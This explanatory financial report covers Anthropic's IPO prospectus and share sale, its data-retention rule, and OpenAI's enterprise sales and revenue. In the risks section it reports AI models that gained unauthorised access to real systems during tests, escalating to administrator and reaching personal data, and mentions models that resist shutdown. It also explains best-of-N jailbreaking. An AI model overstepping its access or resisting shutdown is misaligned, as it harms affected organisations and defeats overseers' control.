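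Readers disagreed about how frankly Anthropic described the dangers. Mills called the filing "unusually candid", citing its warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that resist shutdown. Mowshowitz thought it played the danger down quite a lot. They were probably using different standards. Hardly any other company warns investors about human extinction, but a few careful sentences in 94 pages look mild beside Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, which Nolan noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

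Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them. The omission is mostly because a prospectus is meant to inform investors, but it is fair to object that this limits what the public can learn from one.

### Risks for business customers

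Anthropic wants businesses to give Claude much longer tasks. Franzen describes a plan for millions of agents to work at once on assignments that last for weeks. The prospectus contains unusually useful information about what could go wrong for companies that use these agents.

The first problem is legal responsibility. Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent, negotiating with suppliers, agrees to buy ten times as much steel as the company needs. Anthropic says it's unclear when an agent's actions bind the organisation that deployed it. It is also unclear whether courts would uphold the limits on liability in AI contracts. A human could approve each decision, but Anthropic warns that reviewers may be unable to keep up with the agents, and checking everything would remove much of the reason for using them.

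Anthropic warns that no single insurer could have enough capacity to pay for a catastrophic AI incident, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could not either. The warning doesn't mean that companies can't insure against an ordinary mistake like the steel order. Anthropic may also be unable to pay for every kind of harm itself, and some of its agreements with outside evaluators already expose it to unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties.

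Four of Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Mills. One found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to avoid oversight. That is somewhat reassuring, but for a business customer, an agent that breaks into a system in an effort to finish its task may be nearly as bad as one pursuing its own goals.

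In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded information about Anthropic's privacy, data protection and product safety practices. Such a demand isn't a finding of wrongdoing. The prospectus also covers the data-retention rule for Claude Fable, which gave some buyers a more immediate reason to hesitate.

The dispute with the Pentagon could affect customers with no ties to the military. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump said in February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked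 the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, choose another supplier or demand extra protection in their contracts, whoever wins in court. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) had reported a similar warning from the draft at the start of October. The risk is obvious for a defence contractor, but it has apparently mattered little to most other companies, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled twice in the months around and after Trump's order. It's impossible to tell from the accounts whether sales would have grown even faster without the dispute.

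## OpenAI's drive for business customers and Brockman's statement of 4 November

OpenAI's growth picked up in the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's slowed. OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50%, to about $10 billion, after growing 18% the quarter before. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the rebound to demand for newer models and business products. That summer OpenAI also cut prices, replaced its sales leadership and courted companies that disliked Anthropic's privacy terms. Some of these changes came too late to have much effect on the quarter's revenue.

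### New people in charge of sales

Three executives who ran OpenAI's products and sales left those jobs between April and August. Fidji Simo, who ran products, went on medical leave in April. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then moved to "special projects", and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, took over most of his commercial duties. In July Simo stepped down and became an adviser. In mid-August Lightcap announced plans to leave, and OpenAI replaced Dresser, who had been in the job for about eight months, according to *OpenAI挖角Dali Rajic担任首席营收官* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

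Dresser, who used to run the workplace chat company Slack, wrote on LinkedIn that she was stepping away. In *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission*, Garfinkle (2026) cites sources who suggest that OpenAI let her go, and counts this as the fifth shake-up among its top executives in a year. OpenAI praised her work and kept her on for a handover, which is consistent with her either leaving by choice or being let go.

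Her successor, Dali Rajic, came from the cloud security company Wiz, which Google had recently bought for $32 billion. OpenAI also brought in Chad Peets and RPT Partners to help build the sales team (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI appoints Dali Rajic as Chief Revenue Officer*). In September OpenAI hired Brian McCarthy to the new post of head of worldwide sales. McCarthy had joined SpaceX only a month earlier, when it bought the coding-tool company Cursor. Rajic also recruited two sales executives from the data company Snowflake (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*).

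Rajic and McCarthy had worked together at AppDynamics, a software company that Cisco bought a day before its planned listing. They know how to sell software to large companies and have been through most of an IPO.

Brockman gained responsibilities as other executives left. He took over products when Simo went on leave, and a later reorganisation put him in charge of nearly all commercial operations, according to a report in The Verge cited by Parekh. Altman is still chief executive, but Brockman runs the company day to day. Brockman also provided the management quote when OpenAI announced Dresser's replacement.

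Experts who spoke to The Verge saw the exits as a warning sign. Parekh thinks OpenAI was deliberately changing from a research lab with celebrity executives into a revenue-focused company with one operator. They could both be right. Brockman can now change a price or move engineers to another product without persuading many colleagues, but investors in a 2027 listing would be relying on a sales chief who had held the job for about a year. One of Fortune's sources already wondered whether Rajic would last 12 or 18 months.

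The new sales team can't take much credit for the third quarter. OpenAI's run rate rose from roughly $28 billion at the start of July to about $40 billion by 24 August, when Rajic started, and about $50 billion at the end of September. More than half of the quarter's growth therefore came before he arrived. Large companies also tend to take months to approve a big software contract. Any credit salespeople deserve for the quarter should go mostly to the team that Dresser had built.

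### Codex, the July models and lower prices

OpenAI trailed Anthropic among businesses in the first half of the year, and its coding agent, Codex, attracted limited attention. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, links the change in the third quarter to products such as ChatGPT Work and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in July.

OpenAI put more money into Codex, sought contracts with large companies, and dropped some other projects, including a video app. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which draws on reports by The Wall Street Journal and The Information, adds that demand for the new models and for image models raised API revenue.

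OpenAI may earn much more from companies that already pay for ChatGPT if they start giving tasks to Codex, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

Kitson reported that Brockman wants to go further and combine Codex with ChatGPT in a single system that can carry out tasks by itself. That would make sense commercially, because most office workers will never install a programming tool, but many already use ChatGPT, where OpenAI could offer them an agent. Anthropic is targeting the same workers with Claude Cowork.

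OpenAI also competed by cutting the prices of its latest models, and GPT-5.6 cost much less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By late August, OpenAI's run rate had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, according to Parekh's summary of a Financial Times report. The Wall Street Journal cited outside data suggesting that some of OpenAI's new customers were companies looking for a cheaper substitute for Claude.

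If OpenAI's average price fell 20% between the second and third quarters, customers would have had to use about 87% more for revenue to grow 49%. OpenAI would have had to pay for the computing behind that extra use, so cutting prices is an expensive way to grow unless the new models are also cheaper to run.

The new models were better and cheaper than what businesses could buy before, so the sales figures don't show how much quality and price each contributed. Anthropic's troubles probably helped OpenAI too, since some programmers disliked Anthropic's recent models and many companies thought Fable cost too much.

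In mid-September, businesses in Ramp's data spent more on OpenAI's newest model, Astra, than on Anthropic's Fable, according to Forlini. But Fable was one of Anthropic's less popular products, making up only about 11% of what those businesses spent with Anthropic.

Partners were evidently also a major route to customers, since by September they were keeping around $20 billion a year of what OpenAI's customers paid. The totals don't show how much of that went through Microsoft rather than other partners.

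### The dispute over customers' data

Some businesses, such as banks and hospitals, have strict rules about who may hold their data. AI companies offer them zero data retention, meaning the AI company doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. On 9 June, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. For those models, Anthropic or the cloud company that sold the customer access to Claude would store prompts and answers for 30 days.

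Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives safety as the reason. Some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. If each version has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95%. Each request may look like an isolated oddity, and Anthropic can't compare it with others it has deleted.

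The reaction to the rule overstated its scope. The rule affected only customers with a zero-retention arrangement, because Anthropic already stored other customers' data, and it didn't apply to less capable Claude models. Anthropic's employees could read a conversation only if the company's systems flagged potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time an employee read one.

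*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser on corporate AI who said many companies still had an "almost allergic reaction". The adviser's firm works closely with Anthropic, so the adviser had little reason to exaggerate. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned businesses that they give AI labs their knowledge as well as their money. Microsoft sells its own AI services, so it stood to gain from that warning. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train models on business customers' data, though OpenAI makes an exception for customers who opt in.

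On 19 August, OpenAI countered with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which repeated its existing promise to keep neither prompts nor responses for eligible API customers. It also announced Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

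The text of the requests stays on the customer's own systems, or OpenAI stores it in encrypted form and the customer controls the key. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity. The customer then investigates. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who thinks OpenAI and Anthropic mainly disagree about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wants enough of the content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants to hold only the alert.

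OpenAI's approach should work well when the culprit is a rogue employee or someone with a stolen password. It works less well when the culprit is the customer, because the customer holds the evidence. OpenAI reduces that risk by approving customers first. Customers also have more work, since they have to store the data and look into the alerts.

The promise also has limits, because OpenAI reserves the right in its developer documentation to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention. It could later do what Anthropic did in June.

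The next day, news came that Anthropic would let customers with zero-retention arrangements keep the 30 days of data on their own servers or with certain cloud companies. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without Anthropic storing any data. OpenAI probably affected the timing more than the decision. Anthropic had already discussed alternatives with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce, according to *OpenAI官宣* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic softened the rule in late November, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

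OpenAI's clear advantage on privacy lasted about ten weeks, from 9 June to 20 August. It probably had little effect on OpenAI's revenue, because a bank that rejected the rule could keep using Claude Opus under the old terms. But the rule gave cautious companies a reason to try OpenAI's models just as better and cheaper ones came out, and some of those companies may have stayed.

### The third-quarter results

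OpenAI gave investors its results in a call on 10 November. It hasn't published them, so the figures come from unnamed people and from documents that The Wall Street Journal saw. Dina (2026) collects most of these figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the quarter before | 18% | almost 50% |
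| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% |
| Adjusted costs (revenue plus loss) | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |

Reports of revenue growth over the year differ a little. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that revenue rose nearly threefold, while 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) gives 2.6 times.

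Reports also gave the loss for the quarter as either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion. The smaller, adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Some reports, including *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), omitted the word "adjusted", which made the smaller figure look like the whole operating loss. Neither figure shows how much cash OpenAI used.

On the adjusted measure, which excludes pay in shares, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion and Anthropic made $2.46 billion. With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion and Anthropic lost $567 million. Some reports compared OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss with Anthropic's $567 million loss, which understates the gap between them by about $2.6 billion because only Anthropic's figure includes pay in shares.

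OpenAI's margin improved because revenue grew by a larger percentage than costs, but costs still rose by more in dollars. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 of extra spending for each extra dollar of sales. OpenAI also spends money on research and training future models, so not all of the increase went on serving customers.

If revenue and costs had both kept growing at their third-quarter rates, OpenAI would have broken even on the adjusted measure after about four more quarters. Its revenue would by then have been around $50 billion a quarter, five times its third-quarter level. That would have been a lot to expect even without the stall that followed in the autumn.

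### Did business sales double?

Brockman said that OpenAI's enterprise business doubled in the third quarter. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports a later statement in which OpenAI repeated the claim and specified that it referred to the enterprise run rate. That figure compares the end of the quarter with its beginning, so it doesn't mean that businesses paid twice as much over the whole quarter as they had in the spring.

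The claim is plausible, but it can't account for all of OpenAI's growth. The company's total run rate rose from about $28 billion to $50 billion over the quarter. 金融界 reports that businesses and consumers each brought in about half of revenue, which puts each at about $25 billion by the end of September. If the claim is right, the business run rate would have doubled from $12.5 billion, and the consumer run rate would have risen from $15.5 billion to $25 billion, or about 60% in three months. Consumer sales could have stayed flat only if businesses supplied 88% of revenue by the end of September.

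Neither paid subscriptions nor advertising comes close to explaining a 60% rise in consumer revenue, or $9.5 billion of extra annualized revenue. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users, about 8.5% of its weekly users, and that share was only slightly larger than in the previous quarter. Advertising, which OpenAI introduced in February, had reached a run rate of $1 billion in August.

Programmers may have upgraded their personal subscriptions to use Codex more, and OpenAI may have counted their payments as consumer revenue. The figures for the start of the quarter may also be too low, or different people may have used different definitions. In any case, OpenAI's recovery seems to have included a good deal of revenue that it doesn't classify as enterprise.

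OpenAI had more than two million business customers in August, twice as many as a year earlier, while its enterprise run rate doubled in one quarter. Most of the growth in business revenue must therefore have come from higher spending per customer, which fits Ramp's data.

### Brockman's statement

Brockman spoke on 4 November at a Wall Street Journal technology conference in Napa, California, six days before the investor call and 15 days before Anthropic's shares began trading. He said that the first half of the year had been quite hard and that most of OpenAI's revenue now came from sales to businesses. Asked whether OpenAI would be ready for an IPO the next year, he replied, "I think so." 凤凰网科技 reported the exchange, relaying Reuters, in *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026).

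Brockman's answer was weaker than the headlines, which reported an expectation that OpenAI would be ready to list. Being ready to list is also different from having decided to. Friar had gone further in August, when she told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027. Brockman's answer is evidence that the plan still stood in November, but it gives no month or valuation for the listing.

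His remark about business revenue was more informative. OpenAI had expected businesses to bring in more than half of its revenue by the end of the year, so it reached that point early. According to a CNBC report that Parekh cites, Friar told investors in mid-August that enterprise was already bigger than consumer, so OpenAI may have reached it by then.

The majority was probably slim. If businesses and consumers each supplied about half, "most" could mean 51%, and which group supplied more might depend on how OpenAI classifies some of its sales. For example, businesses pay for the advertisements in ChatGPT, but mostly consumers see them. Advertising had a run rate of $1 billion, about 2% of the total, which is enough to decide the majority if the split is very close.

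Brockman also had an incentive to sound confident, because OpenAI was trying to complete a large funding round before Anthropic listed, and investors had seen Anthropic win business customers all year. But the third-quarter figures support what he said about the first half and are consistent with his statement about business revenue.

### How much ground OpenAI recovered

OpenAI's $10 billion was 59% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from 58% in the second quarter. Both companies grew by nearly half, so the gap in dollars widened from $4.9 billion to $7.0 billion.

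The two companies count partner sales differently, which distorts this comparison. In September, OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion gross and $50 billion net. Applying that ratio to its $10 billion in quarterly revenue gives roughly $14 billion, which would put OpenAI about 17% behind Anthropic rather than 41%.

This assumes that partner sales made up the same share of OpenAI's business throughout the quarter as in September, and that partners kept the same cut. If partner sales grew quickly over the summer, $14 billion is too high. It could also be too low, because the $70 billion figure appeared about a month before the $50 billion one. If OpenAI's own share was $45 billion when the higher figure was calculated, the same method gives $15.6 billion, but Anthropic stays ahead in either case.

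Anthropic's lead was larger among businesses. If they still supplied about 80% of its revenue, as outside analysts estimated in June, it made about $13.6 billion from them in the quarter. OpenAI made about $5 billion from businesses by its own method of counting revenue. Adding the money its partners kept would raise that to only about $9 billion, even if all of it came from business customers.

OpenAI gained ground on Anthropic during the third quarter. Its run rate rose from about half of Anthropic's at the start of July to roughly 70% at the end of September, with each company calculating its run rate by its own method. OpenAI therefore entered the autumn in a much stronger position than its third-quarter revenue suggests, though its run rate then stayed near $50 billion through November.

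## Anthropic's share sale and first weeks of trading, November and December 2026

Anthropic launched its roadshow on 10 November, 15 days after publishing its prospectus, which was the earliest date SEC rules allowed. It planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later it sold 980 million shares at $83, raising $81.3 billion in the largest IPO on record. The shares fell below $83 the following week but closed about 46% above that price on 3 December.

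### The price range

At the top of the range, Anthropic would be worth $1.4 trillion. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that news outlets had reported a figure of $2 trillion only weeks before. Investors had since turned against AI companies. Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections in early November, investors feared stricter regulation and limits on data centres, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5% that week. Nvidia's board then opened an investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who soon left the job. Major investors pushed for a valuation closer to $1 trillion, according to Parekh.

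Anthropic's sales, however, had picked up. Its filing on 10 November reported annualized revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October, up from roughly $71 billion in late September. Revenue had grown about 14% in little more than a month, compared with around 4% a month in late summer. Parekh calculated that a $1.4 trillion valuation was about 17 times annualized revenue, down from about 31 times for the $2 trillion discussed in August. Investors could buy in at little more than half the August multiple just as growth was recovering, which probably explains much of the demand that followed.

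Some headlines valued the company at $1 trillion rather than $1.4 trillion, and both figures were right. Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares after the sale, 7.73 billion in Class A and 5.64 billion in the non-voting Class N, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At $78 each, they were worth about $1.05 trillion. The $1.4 trillion figure is "fully diluted", meaning it also includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, mostly to staff with options or stock awards and to holders of convertible notes. Dividing it by $78 gives about 18 billion shares. Private funding rounds normally use the fully diluted count, so $1.4 trillion is the figure to compare with May's $965 billion.

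The night before the roadshow, banks received different terms, for about 867 million shares at up to $80 each. Anthropic withdrew them within hours, saying the pricing details were inaccurate but not what was wrong with them. It eventually sold more shares, at a higher price, than those terms had proposed.

### Seven suppliers and the public

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering. They agreed to pay the IPO price, so the deal depended on the IPO.

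All seven buyers in the placement make chips or sell computing power, so some of their money will return to them as Anthropic pays its computing bills. The $26 billion would cover about four and a half months of the computing payments due in the year after September. The placement is weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than the public sale, because a supplier can profit from a customer's growth even if it overpays for the customer's shares.

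Google took about $10 billion of the placement, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*. A filing on 17 November gave this as 135.1 million shares, evidently based on a price of $74, the middle of the range. At $83, $10 billion buys about 120 million shares.

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Parekh says 5% to 10% is typical. Under the final terms, 20% of the offering was about 196 million shares, worth $16 billion.

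### From 825 million shares to 980 million

By the Sunday before pricing, investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, and several had placed orders of $10 billion or more. Orders for SpaceX's shares had been about five times its offering. Even allowing for investors' usual exaggeration of how much they want, Anthropic had room to raise both the price and the number of shares.

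Anthropic added 155 million newly issued shares to the offering, bringing it to 980 million. The underwriters had a separate option to buy another 15% from Anthropic at the offer price. The larger offering raised that option from 123.75 million shares to 147 million, and the underwriters bought all of them.

| | Terms on 10 November | Sold on 18 November | With the banks' option |
|---|---|---|---|
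| New shares from Anthropic | 801.4 million | 956.4 million | 1,103.4 million |
| Shares from existing holders | 23.6 million | 23.6 million | 23.6 million |
| Total | 825 million | 980 million | 1,127 million |
| Price | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| Value | $57.8 to $64.4 billion | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |

The placement brought the total to $119.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Co-founders were the only existing holders who sold, and they received just under $2 billion. Anthropic received the other $117.6 billion, before the banks' fees.

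Anthropic's offering beat SpaceX's record with or without the banks' option. SpaceX raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion after its banks used their option, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's initial $81.3 billion was 8% more than SpaceX's initial total, and its total with the option was 9% more than SpaceX's. Comparing Anthropic's initial total with SpaceX's final one would wrongly put SpaceX ahead, because only the SpaceX figure includes the option.

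The money would cover about 20 months of computing payments at the rate due over the year after September. Anthropic already had $6.2 billion of debt, and borrowing had become more expensive for AI companies (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). Selling shares avoids interest and repayments but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

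### The first weeks of trading

The shares first traded publicly at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. They fell close to $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported. That would normally count as a good debut, but futures contracts that let traders bet on the price in advance had implied a 25% gain, according to Dina.

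Multiplying each price by the number of shares gives an estimate of the company's value. At the offer price of $83, the estimate is $1.11 trillion with 13.4 billion shares and $1.49 trillion with 18 billion.

| When | Share price | Compared with $83 | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
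| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6% | $1.18 trillion | $1.59 trillion |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | −11% | $0.99 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | $1.43 trillion | $1.92 trillion |
| 3 December, close | about $121 | +46% | $1.62 trillion | $2.18 trillion |
| 4 December, 9:47 am | $114.44 | +38% | $1.53 trillion | $2.06 trillion |

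On a fully diluted basis, Anthropic reached the $2 trillion valuation reported that summer for a few minutes on its first morning of trading, and again by early December. Even at its lowest, it was worth well over a third more than in May.

The market was falling when Anthropic listed. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.5% just after the open on 19 November but closed down 2.3%. The S&P 500 fell for a fifth straight day and chipmakers' shares also fell, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails to revive AI* (2026). Major US indexes fell to seven-month lows, partly because of worries about the outlook for AI, and traders put the chance of a December interest-rate rise at 94%. Some investors may have sold other AI shares to buy Anthropic's, but $81 billion is small compared with the nearly $2.5 trillion the Nasdaq lost in one session earlier that month.

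Anthropic's shares fell another 9% the next day, when the S&P 500 and the Dow joined the Nasdaq in a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak (Venema, 2026, *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*). Bloomberg also cited Apple's plans for its own AI agent.

On 23 November, Nvidia reinstated Huang and companies that supply AI infrastructure rallied, but Anthropic's shares kept sliding, as Moadel (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*. The general sell-off therefore doesn't explain this further decline. The shares touched $73.85 that week, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated news summary. By then the banks probably couldn't do much to support the price, because they had already taken the extra shares from Anthropic under the option and no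 longer needed to buy them in the market.

The recovery differed just as much from the wider market. Anthropic's shares rose 10.98% on 27 November, while the Nasdaq gained 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). They rose another 15.86% the following Monday, while the Nasdaq gained 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

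Anthropic published no new quarterly accounts in those weeks, so the price swings are weak evidence about its sales. One likely cause of the swings is that few shares were available to trade, since the offering came to only 8.4% of the company. A moderate change in demand can then move the price a lot.

Some buyers may also have been preparing for 21 December, when Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares whatever the price, which gives other investors a reason to buy first.

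Anthropic's shares reached a record $124.17 shortly after the market opened on 4 December, then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 am, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) reported. That was 5.45% below the previous close, which must have been about $121. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8% that day amid bad news about Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

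### Who gained, and when they can sell

Investors who received shares at $83 were up 17% at the close of the first day's trading, while those who bought at the opening price were down 13%. At the stock's low, the second group had lost a third of their money. By 3 December, the first group was up 46% and the second about 9%.

Anthropic could have raised about $15.6 billion more by selling its shares at the first day's closing price. But the shares were trading below $83 within a week, so it's hard to say the company sold them too cheaply.

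Amazon and Google gained the most in dollars. Amazon's stake of nearly 15% was worth roughly $165 billion at the offer price and $240 billion on 3 December. Google's 14% stake rose from about $155 billion to $225 billion. The seven buyers in the private placement, including Google, had a combined paper gain of around $12 billion after two weeks.

Amazon and Google can't turn most of these gains into cash soon. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including many that Anthropic has yet to issue, so they almost certainly bind both companies. Amazon alone has about 2 billion shares, far more than were sold in the IPO, and selling even a fraction of its stake quickly would push the price down. Both companies also have business reasons to stay close to Anthropic. Anthropic says the three big cloud companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners,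 and competitors". Sales through them brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell sooner. From the first day of trading, they could sell up to 10% of their combined holdings, or about 315 million shares, worth $30.6 billion at that day's closing price. Nobody outside the company yet knows how many they sold. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but the total doesn't separate shares sold by this group from those that other people bought and resold.

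Anthropic will release further shares in stages rather than all at once after the usual 180 days:

| Date | Shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November | up to 315 million |
| 15 December | up to 303 million |
| 5 January | up to 303 million |
| 19 January | up to 353 million |
| 2 February | up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | about 1.7 billion |

### Doubts about the price

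The fund manager Michael Kramer argued in MarketWatch that this schedule could drag the share price down for a year. By 2 February, the number of tradable shares will have grown from 1.127 billion to about 2.75 billion. If demand doesn't grow with supply, the price should fall.

Kramer is right that the supply is large, but the dates are in the prospectus, so investors could allow for them when they decided what to pay. Holders may also choose to keep their shares. The price rose 37% in the two weeks after Kramer's article, but no further shares had come out of lock-up by then, so the rise doesn't refute him. The release on 15 December will be the first test of his argument, and index funds will be buying only a few days later.

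The first analysts to publish forecasts were more optimistic. They worked for firms that hadn't helped sell the shares, so they had less reason than the underwriters to flatter the company. Needham set a target of $150, and the average across five "buy" ratings was about $116, according to Dina. If all five gave targets, the other four averaged about $107. The shares passed $116 within two weeks, so investors who bought on 3 December paid more than these analysts' average target. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global started coverage without a rating or a target.

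Callie Cox of the wealth manager Plancorp warned that popular IPOs rarely do well straight away, which proved right for about a week.

### Public objections

In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic's listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. During the roadshow, the venture investor Jack Selby warned that a weak offering could hurt confidence in other AI shares, and that later sales by insiders could contribute to a wider market correction, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

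Warren was right about volatility, since the highest price in the first weeks was 68% above the lowest. Her stronger argument, though, is about ordinary savers rather than risk to the financial system. Shareholders lose money when a share price falls, but unlike lenders they can't demand repayment from the company, so raising $117.6 billion from shares was probably safer for the system than borrowing it. Savers have less choice, because from 21 December people with money in a Nasdaq-100 fund will own a little of Anthropic whether or not they think it's worth $2 trillion. Warren's party will control both chambers of Congress in 2027, which could give her more influence over the rules for such companies.

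Other critics were more concerned with how Anthropic would use the money. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. The next day, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco.

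The statement couldn't have affected the offer price, because the banks had been due to stop taking orders the previous afternoon. Its central accusation has some support in Anthropic's filings. The company warned investors of "a considerable safety risk" in having AI develop its own successors, but it was doing so anyway. Its safety policy sets a threshold for faster progress at roughly a doubling of the pace of AI development, driven substantially by AI. Anthropic expected that it might soon reach that threshold. According to Nolan, the company said that no current model had crossed it and that it was considering new policies to keep people in control.

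Anthropic mainly answers that the whole industry has to slow down together, as Amodei urged in September. That is a serious argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't address the complaint that the IPO gave Anthropic another $117.6 billion to race with. Whether that money makes the world safer depends largely on whether Anthropic would use its lead to slow down when it mattered, and the critics who signed the statement evidently didn't trust it to do so.

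## OpenAI's stalled sales and its path to a listing in 2027

On 3 December, when Anthropic's shares were 46% above their offer price, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's sales had stopped growing. According to Forlini, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal plan. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, reports instead that OpenAI had expected nearly 20% more than $50 billion. The target was around $60 billion by either account.

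To reach the target, OpenAI would have had to grow by about 10% a month, half its third-quarter pace, so the plan already allowed for a sharp slowdown.

The run rate is a rough figure. OpenAI calculates it by adding its subscription sales to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The company declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation. If "recent" means the last week or two of November, Thanksgiving may have lowered the projection, but the holiday probably can't explain most of a $10 billion shortfall.

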